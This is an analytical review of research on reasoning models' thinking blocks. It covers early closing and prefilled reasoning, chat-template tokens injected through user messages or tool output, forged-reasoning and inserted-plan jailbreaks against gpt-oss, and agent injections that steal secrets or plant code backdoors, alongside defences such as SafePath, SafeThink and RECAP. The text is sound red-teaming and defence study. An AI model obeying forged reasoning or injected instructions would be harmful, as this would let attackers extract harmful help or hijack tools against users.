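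The gaps were larger at 8B with two other judges. By the SORRY-Bench judge's ratings, the model fulfilled 37.1% of harmful requests with thinking off and 58.6% with it on. Llama Guard 2 rated 3.6% of the AILuminate responses unsafe with thinking off and 9.1% with it on. These judges use different standards and may have counted harmful text in the reasoning, so the gaps don't directly measure how many more answers became unsafe. Both judges' rates were higher with thinking on, as were the main judge's.

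The effect is much smaller on Qwen3's answers than on those of the distilled R1 models. One likely reason is that Qwen3's harmful content is less concentrated in its reasoning. In Latif and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's reasoning was unsafe less often than its answers at every model size, for example 15.5% against 20.0% at 8B. In the R1 responses to StrongReject, reasoning was unsafe 57.2% of the time and answers 36.5%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and judges differed, but it is consistent with early closing helping most when the reasoning itself is the problem.

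Because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on both modes, the model may also have learned to refuse somewhat differently in each. The comparison therefore measures the effect of switching modes and can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Other measurements of Qwen3

Larger Qwen3 models show the same pattern on jailbreak prompts. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Turning thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14B, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32B. The largest model had the largest increase, which is another reason to doubt that the effect simply fades with size. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often with thinking on in almost all the models it tested, including Qwen3 and distilled R1 models.

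*SafeRBench* (2025) is an exception. It found that thinking made the 0.6B and 235B Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer. With thinking on, the mid-sized models refused more often, and any harmful help they gave was harder to act on. *SafeRBench* measured risk levels and how usable a response was, while the other comparisons mostly counted unsafe or successful responses. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but the higher refusal rate is harder to explain this way. Most of the evidence suggests that Qwen3 is slightly safer with thinking off, but that may not hold for every model size or set of prompts.

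Turning thinking off also gives little protection when a harmful request is rewritten in an effective style. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including appeals to authority and translations into other languages. Under the most effective style for each model, the Qwen3 models fulfilled between 92.6% and 95.3% of the requests with thinking off, compared with 97.9% to 99.1% with thinking on.

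### The cost in accuracy

An empty block also makes a model worse at difficult problems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues call this the unthinking vulnerability in *To Think or Not to Think*. In 2025 they added an empty thinking block to the chat templates of seven open-weight reasoning models and tested the models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The models skipped their reasoning on at least 90% of the problems. Accuracy and response length both fell by about 80% relative to normal use.

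The researchers also found ways to cause this without editing the template. In one, an attacker fine-tunes a model to write an empty block when the user's message contains a chosen phrase. In another, the attacker uses the GCG search to find a string of tokens that has the same effect when added to the question. After the fine-tuning attack, the phrase cut the accuracy of four distilled R1 models, in relative terms, by 22% to 34% on MATH-500, a broader set of maths problems, and by 71% to 90% on the harder AIME problems.

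These attacks threaten people who rely on a model for correct answers, because they can get a poorly reasoned answer to an ordinary question. In an attack on refusals, by contrast, the person asking wants harmful help and the model gives it. A high success rate for skipping the reasoning therefore doesn't measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests. In the R1 experiments, the same empty block that makes a model much worse at maths also makes it refuse more.

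The loss of accuracy probably matters to someone seeking harmful help too, because a model that has skipped its reasoning is likely to do badly on a harmful task that needs several steps of careful reasoning, even if it complies. The loss may be smaller in models that can reason outside the block. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. The empty block had moved some of the working into the answer, but accuracy still fell from 63% to 24%.

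Zhu and colleagues also propose early closing as a defence. A separate monitor reads the reasoning as the model writes it and closes the block if the reasoning becomes risky. They report that this improves safety on harmful inputs.

### Early closing without any compliant text

Closing the thinking block early is by itself a poor way to get harmful help from the distilled R1 models and most of the Qwen3 models tested. This may be because the model still writes the first few tokens of the answer, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training in earlier chat models was strongest in those tokens.

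ZeroThink and LessThink both prevent the model from writing its own reasoning, but LessThink also puts a single sentence in the thinking block that assumes the model will answer. On the WildJailbreak prompts, that sentence lowered the 7B model's safety score from 89.2% to 64.0%. The 70B model's score fell much less, from 98.8% to 94.8%.

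## 2025: Writing the first lines of the model's reasoning

LessThink closes the thinking block after one ready-made sentence. An attacker can also leave the block open so that the model continues the reasoning before it answers. In experiments from 2025 onwards, models often continued the attacker's line of reasoning instead of reconsidering and refusing.

### Three words that undid a refusal

An early example came from research on censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list every topic that a model refuses to discuss, without access to its training data. In their example, DeepSeek-R1 declined to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. When the researchers put three neutral words after the opening think tag, as if the model had begun by noting that it knew the answer, the model recalled the student-led protests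 in its reasoning and described them in its answer.

Those three words contained no promise to help and no mention of the protests. But Rager and colleagues give this only as an illustration, without a success rate. The example also concerns political censorship, and such refusals may be easier to undo than refusals to help with weapons.

In their main experiments, the researchers wrote the start of a list of forbidden topics and let the model complete it. Each topic it named became the starting point for another list. A prefill can put the researchers' assumptions into the model's output, so they checked every topic again without one. The model had to write six requests about the topic and then respond to them, and the topic counted as forbidden if it refused at least half the time. Tulu-3-8B has no thinking block, and its safety training data is public. On that model, the method found 83%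 of the 36 known topics, compared with 77% for direct questions. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled version of R1, the prefills exposed politically sensitive topics that direct questions had missed.

Rager and colleagues also compared five positions for the inserted text, using a version of the 70B model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. Text at the start of the thinking block drew out 16 of 17 groups of topics, more than text in any other position. The comparison measured how well a model lists topics, so it is only weak evidence about the best position for an attack.

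In the experiments on early closing, the distilled R1 models refused more harmful requests after an empty thinking block, which could mean that they refused more of everything. But when Rager and colleagues forced an empty block on 100 harmless questions that the 70B model normally answered, it refused only three. These were everyday questions about tea, tyres and tides, and requests that merely sound dangerous would be a harder test.

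### How the opening affects the answer

Let x be the request, ẑ the opening that the attacker writes, r the rest of the reasoning and a the answer. The probability of an answer is then

$$P(a \mid x, \hat{z}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x, \hat{z}) \; P(a \mid x, \hat{z}, r).$$

The opening appears in both factors. It changes which reasoning the model is likely to write next, and it is still in the context when the model writes its answer.

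The model can still recover, either while reasoning or in the answer. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, unsafe answers followed unsafe reasoning far more often than they followed safe reasoning, so an attacker gains a lot by making unsafe reasoning more likely.

### Giving one model another model's opening

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (first released October 2025, revised August 2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues measured how much the opening of a model's reasoning affects the safety of its answer. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about each of 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests, put them at the start of another model's thinking block, and let that model finish the reasoning and answer. GPT-4o judged whether the final answer was safe.

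The openings came from two distilled R1 models: the 1.5B model, the least safe of the five tested, and the 32B model, the safest. The table shows the safety scores.

| Model that finishes the response | No prefill | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 14.01% | 13.31% | 51.12% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 35.94% | 20.77% | 63.58% |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 57.83% | 45.05% | 71.24% |
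| R1 distilled, 14B | 67.75% | 47.59% | 69.33% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 72.20% | 35.14% | 74.44% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 95.21% | 76.68% | 84.35% |

With the 1.5B model's opening, the 32B model gave 110 safe answers instead of 226. It was the safest R1 model in normal use, but its safety score fell the most and ended up below those of the 8B and 14B models. A model's ordinary safety score can therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles reasoning it didn't write.

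Two entries in the table serve as controls. When the 1.5B and 32B models continued from their own openings, their scores changed by only 0.7 and 2.2 points. Inserting 200 words evidently does little by itself, so the large changes must come from their content.

The 1.5B model wrote these openings, and nobody designed them as attacks. Some of them probably led to safe answers, and an attacker could choose openings more likely to produce harmful answers. But at 200 words, they are much longer than the three-word opening in the Tiananmen example. Some may already contain the beginning of harmful instructions, or a decision to refuse, which would leave less of the outcome to the second model.

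### Two averages that look very different

Peng and colleagues summarise the R1 results as an average fall of 36.4% with the unsafe opening and an average rise of 91.7% with the safe one. Most of the difference between these figures comes from how they calculate the averages, not from the safe opening being more powerful.

Both figures are means of relative changes. For each model, the researchers divide the change in its score by its original score, and then they average the results over the four R1 models that did not write the opening. For the unsafe opening, this gives

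$$\frac{42.2 + 22.1 + 29.8 + 51.3}{4} \approx 36.4\%.$$

For the safe opening, with the models in order of size from 1.5B to 14B, it gives

$$\frac{264.9 + 76.9 + 23.2 + 2.3}{4} \approx 91.8\%,$$

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The 1.5B model dominates this average. Its score rose by 37 points, but from a starting point of only 14, so the relative rise is 265%. Without it, the average rise is 34%.

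The unsafe opening lowered scores by an average of 21.3 percentage points, and the safe one raised them by almost as much, 19.9 points. The gain from the safe opening was smaller when the original score was higher. The 14B model's gain could easily be noise, because it was only 1.6 points, or five answers out of 313, and the model's score without a prefill differs by almost a point between two tables in the same paper.

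The 1.5B model rarely refused when it wrote its own reasoning, but it gave safe answers to about half the requests when it started from a better opening. It was evidently able to refuse many of these requests but seldom started its reasoning in a way that led to a refusal.

### Why both openings made Qwen3 less safe

Qwen3-4B lost 18.5 points with the 1.5B model's opening and 10.9 with the 32B model's. The 32B model is the safest of the R1 models, but Qwen3-4B is much safer than any of them, so even the 32B model's opening replaced reasoning that would probably have been better.

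This suggests that an opening shifts a model's behavior towards that of the model that wrote it. The shift is only partial. Continuing from the 32B model's words, Qwen3-4B scored 84%, between the 32B model's 74% and its own usual 95%. Continuing from the 1.5B model's words, it scored 77%, while the 1.5B model scored only 13%. Qwen3-4B's own training still made a large difference after 200 words of another model's reasoning.

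Another possibility is that any unfamiliar text disrupts Qwen3-4B's refusals. The safety table can't rule this out because it has no run in which Qwen3-4B continues from its own opening. Peng and colleagues do include such a run in their over-refusal test, which scores how often the model helps with requests from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model that finishes the response | No prefill | Opening from the 32B model | Opening from Qwen3-4B |
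|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 32B | 97.2% | 97.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 84.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

Qwen3-4B's own opening hardly changed its score, and the 32B model's opening made it more helpful, which general disruption doesn't explain very well. The 32B model's openings made Qwen3-4B more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while Qwen3-4B's openings made the 32B model refuse more harmless requests. An opening seems to pass on a general readiness to comply or refuse, which would explain why safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions.

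The pattern was similar in mathematics. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's opening lowered the 32B model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%, although the 32B model could solve many of the problems it now got wrong. The 32B model's opening raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%. That rise is harder to interpret, since the start of a good solution may already contain much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

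### Writing a safer opening

Whoever runs a model can also use an opening to try to make it safer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* had already tested this in March 2025. Its method is a small piece of software that watches the output for a chosen string, such as the opening think tag, and adds a sentence after it. The model needs no further training. For the safety tests, the sentence was "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant."

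The researchers tested this on three distilled R1 models, using XSTest's 200 harmful requests. The models normally refused fewer than 20% of them. The added sentence raised the refusal rate by around 40 points, but the models still complied with many of the requests. On SORRY-Bench, the 32B model refused about 87% of harmful requests when given both a standard safety prompt and the added sentence, almost 20 points more than with the prompt alone.

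The researchers suggest that text in the reasoning works better than text in the prompt because the model attends more to it. Their attention maps show that, while reasoning, the model draws mostly on its earlier reasoning and relatively little on the user's message. Such maps show where a model takes information from, but they don't prove that this pattern makes text in the reasoning more effective.

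In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned distilled R1 models to write the safe opening themselves at the start of the thinking block when they received a harmful request. The opening, called the safety primer, is the eight-token sentence "Let's think about safety first". The training examples ended after the primer, with the block still open, so they didn't teach the models how to reason afterwards. The 8B model needed only 40 harmful prompts, 40 maths problems and a minute and a half of training. The 7B model trained on 400 harmful prompts for about four minutes.

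They also tested a version without training, in which the software inserts the primer before every response. The table gives harmfulness scores, so lower is better.

| Model and benchmark | Normal reasoning | Primer inserted by software | Model trained to write the primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 7B, StrongReject | 49.2 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| R1 distilled 7B, BeaverTails | 41.4 | 22.1 | 12.7 |
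| R1 distilled 8B, StrongReject | 37.3 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| R1 distilled 8B, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 20.7 | 7.7 |

The perfect StrongReject score comes from only 60 prompts. BeaverTails has 1,000, so its results are less affected by chance. Closing the block with ZeroThink made the untrained models safer than inserting the primer did, but it reduced accuracy much more. The 32B model averaged 74.9% accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks normally, 74.1% with the primer and 55.2% with an empty block.

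### Correcting the reasoning as it happens

A safe opening doesn't guarantee safe reasoning. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give an example of a model that begins with the safety primer but still plans how to hide malicious code in a file. Their own method, SafeThink, intervenes only after a problem appears.

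SafeThink uses a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, to score each step of the reasoning. If a step scores below a fixed threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples new versions of the step. The researchers chose that phrase from a set of short corrections written by GPT-4. Phrases that mentioned safety brought the score above the threshold, but phrases that only told the model to think again didn't. Sampling up to 20 new versions without any phrase also failed, whereas two were enough with the chosen phrase.

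The tests covered six open-weight models that reason about both images and text. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in the reasoning or the answer, which is a strict standard for a defence.

| Defence, averaged over models | Attack success rate | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Empty thinking block | 31.1% | 54.4% |
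| Safety primer inserted by software | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

On the Hades benchmark, which hides harmful material in images, SafeThink lowered the attack success rate against one model, R1-Onevision, from 69.1% to 5.7%. It added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to the average response.

These results probably overstate the method's benefit a little. The researchers chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four attack benchmarks they used for testing. SafeThink also uses a second model and makes several attempts at each step, which the primer does not. Even so, the choice of phrase is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

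All three methods work best near the start of the reasoning. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, the same kind of sentence had less effect in the middle or near the end. Jeung and colleagues found that StrongReject scores were lower with a safety phrase at the start than with a similar phrase at the end, by 30.4 points on the 7B model and 18.1 points on the 8B model. Ghosal and colleagues allowed SafeThink to intervene only in the first few steps, and three steps were enough for most of the improvement in the cases they examined. This fits the cross-model results, where the first 200 words strongly influenced everything after them.

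### The cost to harmless requests

A defence that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so over-refusal matters too. Thinking Intervention has the clearest figures on this. In normal use, the distilled R1 models answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 harmless requests. Adding the sentence lowered that rate by less than 2 points for the 14B and 32B models and by more for the 7B model. A longer, more detailed safety instruction increased refusals of harmful requests but also made the 32B model refuse more harmless ones. With an added prompt that put safety before other goals, the 32B model refused about 75% of harmful requests and complied with 95% of harmless ones.

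Jeung and colleagues measured how SafePath affected reasoning accuracy. The trained 7B model scored 94.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as before, while the 8B model fell from 90.4% to 84.0%. They also trained the 8B model with blunter openings. One that called the request harmful lowered the BeaverTails score to 2.7, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.6%. In their example, the model refused an ordinary currency-exchange problem. The wording of the opening can therefore affect whether a model thinks about safety or stops helping.

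SafeThink left MathVista accuracy almost unchanged, presumably because the monitor rarely flags a maths problem as unsafe. But maths accuracy doesn't measure how a model treats a harmless question that sounds violent, such as how to kill a Python process. If the monitor misclassifies such a question as violent, it could trigger a correction that leads to a refusal. The effect of SafePath and SafeThink on over-refusal is therefore much less certain than their effect on accuracy.

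### Who gets to write the opening

These defences depend on controlling the same text an attacker wants to write. A company hosting a model can insert a safe opening and run a monitor, and its users can't remove either. But Thinking Intervention and SafeThink exist only in the software around the model, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out.

A hosted service also loses some of this protection if it lets users write the model's reasoning, which Brůna and colleagues found DeepSeek's beta interface allows. Thinking Intervention warns about this and advises providers to weigh the risks before offering such access. SafeThink's monitor might still catch a hostile opening, but if the attacker has already written 200 words, any correction comes after the point where corrections work best.

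The trained version of SafePath is different because the model has learned to write the primer itself, but an attacker can still fill the position where the primer would normally appear. Jeung and colleagues tested this by starting the reasoning with a sentence that promised clear instructions. They again used 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, so the results can be roughly compared with the scores without a prefill.

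| Model | No prefill | Hostile opening |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 7B, original | 41.4 | 26.2 |
| R1 distilled 7B, trained with SafePath | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| R1 distilled 8B, original | 36.2 | 18.1 |
| R1 distilled 8B, trained with SafePath | 7.7 | 8.6 |

Unless the two tests scored responses differently, the hostile opening made the original models less harmful and was therefore a poor attack. It made the SafePath models somewhat more harmful, as expected if it displaced the primer, but they were still less harmful than the originals. One reason may be that the SafePath models can write the primer later in a response. The trained 8B model wrote it an average of 1.7 times per response on StrongReject and more than eight times under PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting the request.

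This is encouraging, but surviving a weak attack is little evidence of how the trained models would handle 200 words of unsafe reasoning. Peng and colleagues later trained models on openings of that kind, rewarding them for recovering.

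## From October 2025: Template tokens inserted through the user's message

Someone who can only type a user message can sometimes get an effect similar to prefilling. If the serving software converts typed text into reserved tokens, the model may treat part of the user's message as its own earlier reply or finished reasoning.

### How typed text becomes structure

Many serving programs insert the user's message into the chat template before tokenizing the combined text. If the message contains the text of a template marker, the tokenizer can turn it into the reserved token, as it does for the template's own markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues confirmed this in vLLM 0.11.0, a common serving program (*Same Bytes, Different Authority*, 2026). All six markers they checked reached the model as reserved tokens, from both user messages and tool output.

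*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares inserting template tokens through the user's message to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. One of the paper's attacks adds a made-up earlier exchange to the user's message, including an assistant reply that has started to comply, and then asks the model to continue. With ten attempts per request, the paper's attacks succeeded on 89% of AdvBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B.

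Inserting template tokens through the user's message isn't quite a prefill, because the template still closes the user's turn and opens a new assistant turn after the inserted text. The model writes the first token of its reply itself, so the attacker can make a compliant opening more likely but can't force one. With a reasoning model, the attacker can instead insert a completed thinking block and hope that the model goes straight to the answer.

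*Virtual Context* (2024) had already used reserved tokens in user input to strengthen other jailbreaks. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, found that two hosting platforms, Poe and HuggingChat, didn't filter out reserved tokens, and that filtering alone wouldn't protect open-weight models.

### Four attacks on models that reason about safety

*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, mainly gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about its safety policy before answering, and they refuse almost every direct harmful request. The researchers tried four ways to bypass that reasoning.

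| Attack | What the attacker adds or changes | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | A short, finished reasoning stage concluding that the request is allowed | 57% to 70% | 88% to 96% |
| Optimised suffix | A string, found with the GCG search, that makes the model skip to its final answer | 67% to 75% | not given |
| Disguised request | Wording that resembles harmless requests which models often refuse by mistake | 63% to 73% | 76% to 81% |
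| Inserted plan | Forged reasoning that sets out in detail what the answer should contain | 88% to 92% | 94% to 97% |

The ranges cover five test sets with 1,883 harmful requests in total. The suffix results come from a model the researchers ran themselves, because the search needs gradients. The other results come from a hosted service, so those attacks worked without control of decoding. The larger model was more vulnerable to all three attacks tested on both models.

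Each rate is an average over four judges, which looked only at the final answer. Some of their standards are generous: one judge only searches for refusal phrases, and another counts any answer that scores above 0.1 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Counting only the answers that all four judges called harmful lowers the rates somewhat. When the researchers ran gpt-oss-20b themselves on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the inserted plan averaged 91%, and all four judges called the answer harmful for 80% of requests. Forged reasoning averaged 62%, and all four judges called the answer harmful for 52% of requests.

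Forged reasoning was much weaker on other open models. It scored 6% on StrongREJECT against Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, under 2% against Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 18% against the 8B distilled R1 model. Peng and colleagues' judge had rated about 42% of that R1 model's ordinary StrongREJECT answers unsafe. The two R1 figures come from different judges, but the forged block may have made the model safer, as closing the block early did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The inserted plan scored higher than forged reasoning, with 32% on Qwen3, 42% on Phi-4 and 44% on R1. The comparison is less reliable on the other test sets, because three of the forged-reasoning figures for R1 match those for Qwen3 to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

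Chen and colleagues also fed gpt-oss-20b its own earlier reasoning as user input, with the same tokens in the same positions. The model's next-token probabilities necessarily matched those in normal generation because the input was identical. A more informative test used 20 factual questions in subjects such as geography and chemistry. When the researchers inserted incorrect reasoning, the model gave the incorrect answer to 16 of them, so forged reasoning affects more than safety.

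### Stripping, escaping and checking the output

Chen and colleagues tested three simple defences on gpt-oss-20b with the StrongREJECT requests. Stripping deletes reserved tokens from the user's message. Escaping adds a backslash to them so that the tokenizer treats them as ordinary text. A structure check rejects any response that lacks a complete reasoning stage followed by a final answer.

The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates from three judges: Llama Guard, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT evaluator.

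| Attack | Stripping | Escaping | Structure check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | 0% to 0.3% | 0% to 4.8% | 0% |
| Forged reasoning, rewritten without reserved tokens | 33% to 38% | 33% to 38% | 32% to 50% |
| Optimised suffix | 21% to 27% | 21% to 27% | 34% to 36% |
| Disguised request | 22% to 34% | 23% to 36% | 38% to 40% |
| Inserted plan | 24% to 85% | 26% to 84% | 31% to 54% |

All three defences stopped the original forged-reasoning attack but not a version that used only ordinary words and kept the normal output structure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the model's learned behaviour and that no simple filter will fix it.

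I think the paper understates what stripping achieved. It emphasises that the inserted plan still succeeded 85% of the time, but that figure comes from the judge with the low threshold. Under the HarmBench classifier, the rate was 24%. Without any defence, all four judges had agreed that 80% of the answers to this attack were harmful, so the HarmBench classifier must have flagged at least that many. By its standard, stripping cut the attack's success rate from at least 80% to 24%, and that of the disguised request from at least 76% to 23%.

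The paper says that neither of these attacks ever relied on reserved tokens, which doesn't fit such large falls. Elsewhere it says that the inserted plan uses them and that the disguised request was combined with forged reasoning. The suffix contains no template tokens, so stripping shouldn't affect it, yet its average on StrongREJECT was 73% without a defence. Given the three rates under stripping, the four-judge average there could be at most 44%, even if the fourth judge counted every response as a success. The runs must have differed in some way the paper doesn't explain.

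Wording can still have a large effect without reserved tokens. The inserted plan had some success even against GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, where users have no access to those tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation based on the internal states of gpt-oss-20b. The paper measured how strongly those states associated each passage with reasoning, user text or another role. Across 313 attacks, forged reasoning in the user's message scored 79.1% as reasoning, higher than the model's genuine reasoning, and only 3.2% as user text. The paper attributes this to the style of the text.

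### The same characters with and without a reserved token

Removing a marker changes both the text and the tokens, so the stripping experiment can't show which one matters. To separate them, Zhan and colleagues kept every character the same and encoded each forged marker either as one reserved token or as several ordinary text tokens.

They studied prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In each test, the agent called a tool to help a user, and the tool's output contained a forged system message with the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent then called the tool the attacker had named, so these results measure hijacked actions rather than harmful answers.

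Splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, which could affect the model. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere until the prompt was equally long. They define the gap as

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{reserved, length-matched}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary pieces}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The next table gives the results for 400 cases in which the attacker wanted the agent to use a harmful tool.

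| Model | Reserved token | Reserved token, length-matched | Ordinary pieces | Plain words, no template | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |

The extra length made almost no difference. With data-stealing attacks included, the gap was between 39 and 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. On Llama and Seed-OSS, a forged template without its reserved tokens did worse than the same instruction labelled in plain words.

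Qwen3-8B followed the forged template most of the time even without reserved tokens, but in that setting, capitalising the first letter of each marker cut the success rate by 39 points.

Reasoning seems to help the attacker here by letting Qwen3-8B recognise a forged turn that it would otherwise often ignore. With reasoning turned off, the success rate of attacks using ordinary pieces fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks using reserved tokens became slightly more successful. The gap between the two grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. For Qwen3-32B, the gap grew less, from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

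An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect from splitting the markers on Qwen3-8B. It measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny change with the same measure. On Llama-3.1 the probability fell by 40 points, which suggests that on Qwen3-8B it was too close to its maximum to show a difference.

### Where a reserved token gets its authority

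A language model represents each input token as a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1, using the vector of a different reserved token kept attack success at 96.1%. The vector of the most similar ordinary token gave 98.4%, as good as the real marker, but the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces gave only 58.4%. The marker's authority therefore depends on what its vector represents to the model, and its reserved status isn't essential. On Qwen3-8B, another reserved token's vector also preserved the attack, but neither ordinary vector restored the success lost by splitting the markers into ordinary pieces.

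Models appear to acquire this preference when developers train them to follow instructions and hold conversations. The researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, measuring the difference in score between the attacker's tool and the user's tool. None of the base models favoured the reserved marker, and all the tuned versions did. The difference rose from 0.15 to 7.82 on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from −0.46 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B.

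Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because reserved tokens appear only at real turn boundaries during that training, so their vectors become a reliable signal that a new speaker, possibly one with instructions, has begun. A forged marker has the same vector, so it triggers the same response. This explanation fits their results well. It doesn't contradict the evidence on style from gpt-oss, which they didn't attack, because a model can learn to recognise a role from its marker, its writing style or both, and the balance evidently differs between models.

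The gap was smaller in longer agent tasks. It was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B across 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Think tags around an injected thought

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested whether think tags make forged reasoning more effective. They gave each model 150 fictional customer records and told it never to share personal data. They then sent user messages containing a short fake thought, such as a claim that the user had already passed an identity check, followed by a request for the data. They ran 100 such prompts ten times each, with and without think tags around the thought.

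| Model | Without think tags | With think tags | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% | +9.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% | −1.2 |

These rates measure data leakage, counting any run in which a complete protected value appeared in the reasoning or the answer, so they are weak evidence of how readily the models would help with a weapon. Tags more than tripled the rate on GLM-5.3-Flash. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The result for Qwen3.8-27B is less certain than 1,000 runs per condition would suggest, because the runs repeat only 100 prompts. The comparison changes the text and possibly the reserved tokens together, so it can't show which of them affected GLM.

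Illendula and colleagues warn that stripping tags can move leaks into the reasoning, where a filter on final answers would miss them. Without tags, the share of leaks found only in the reasoning was higher on two models, but there were fewer leaks overall. Their percentages imply that the number of leaks found only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 on Qwen3.8-27B but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash, so the warning holds for one of those two models.

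That experiment used single messages and no tools. The researchers also tested agents by hiding the injected thoughts in a document that an agent had to summarise. The attacker's aim was either to steal secrets from the agent's machine or to add a backdoor to a code repository. When the thought imitated the model's own reasoning, MiniMax-M2.5 completed the theft in 42% of runs with tags and 8% without, and added the backdoor in 50% and 10%. GLM-5.2 was much more resistant. Thoughts in its own style led to theft in 16% of runs with tags and 2% without, and to no successful backdoors. Neither model carried out the attack when the document gave the same goal as ordinary instructions.

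The imitation thoughts came from each model's actual reasoning about the task, so they also contained that model's plan. Their advantage over ordinary instructions may come partly from this plan. The comparison between tagged and untagged versions isn't affected, because both used the same thoughts.

### What a hosted service can do

A service can tokenize its own template and the user's text separately, so that nothing a user types becomes a reserved token. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text, but it covers only tokens that the developer has declared special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models and found that the option missed some tool or reasoning markers in 255 of them. It missed Qwen3's think tags, for example, but none of these markers in the two gpt-oss models.

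The researchers built an encoder that closes the gap, and it left all 562 ordinary tool outputs they tried unchanged. But an attacker can search for other spellings that have a similar effect. With more than 100 candidates tried per model, the best attack still succeeded 92.2% of the time on Llama-3.1, down from 98.0% without the defence, and 72.6% on Seed-OSS, down from 84.8%.

Changing a model's template to one that attackers can't guess can make the model less helpful. When Meng and colleagues retrained Gemma-2-2B for one pass on 10,000 examples in Llama-3's format, its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

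Services can also look for the effects of an attack. Illendula and colleagues recommend filtering the reasoning as well as the answer, monitoring an agent's tool calls, and restricting what the agent can access. They also propose a classifier to detect text written in the deployed model's reasoning style, but they haven't tested one. Chen and colleagues suggest a separate check on the reasoning.

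Someone who runs the model themselves can leave out all of these defences and doesn't need to trick a tokenizer. For open-weight models, Chen and colleagues therefore want refusal training to cover the final answer too, so that the model can still refuse after an attacker bypasses its reasoning.

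## From October 2025: Training models to recover from prefilled reasoning

In October 2025, Peng and colleagues introduced RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), a defence trained into a reasoning model's weights. During training, they insert bad reasoning into the thinking block and reward the model if its final answer is still good.

In recovery examples for chat models, each harmful opening was followed by a refusal for the model to imitate. RECAP supplies only the opening, and the model has to reach a good answer on its own.

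### Where the bad reasoning comes from

For each harmful request, the 7B distilled R1 model generates five reasoning traces. The researchers rate the traces with Llama Guard and keep one classified as unsafe. If none is, they keep the one rated least likely to be safe. They use the first 500 words of that trace as the prefill.

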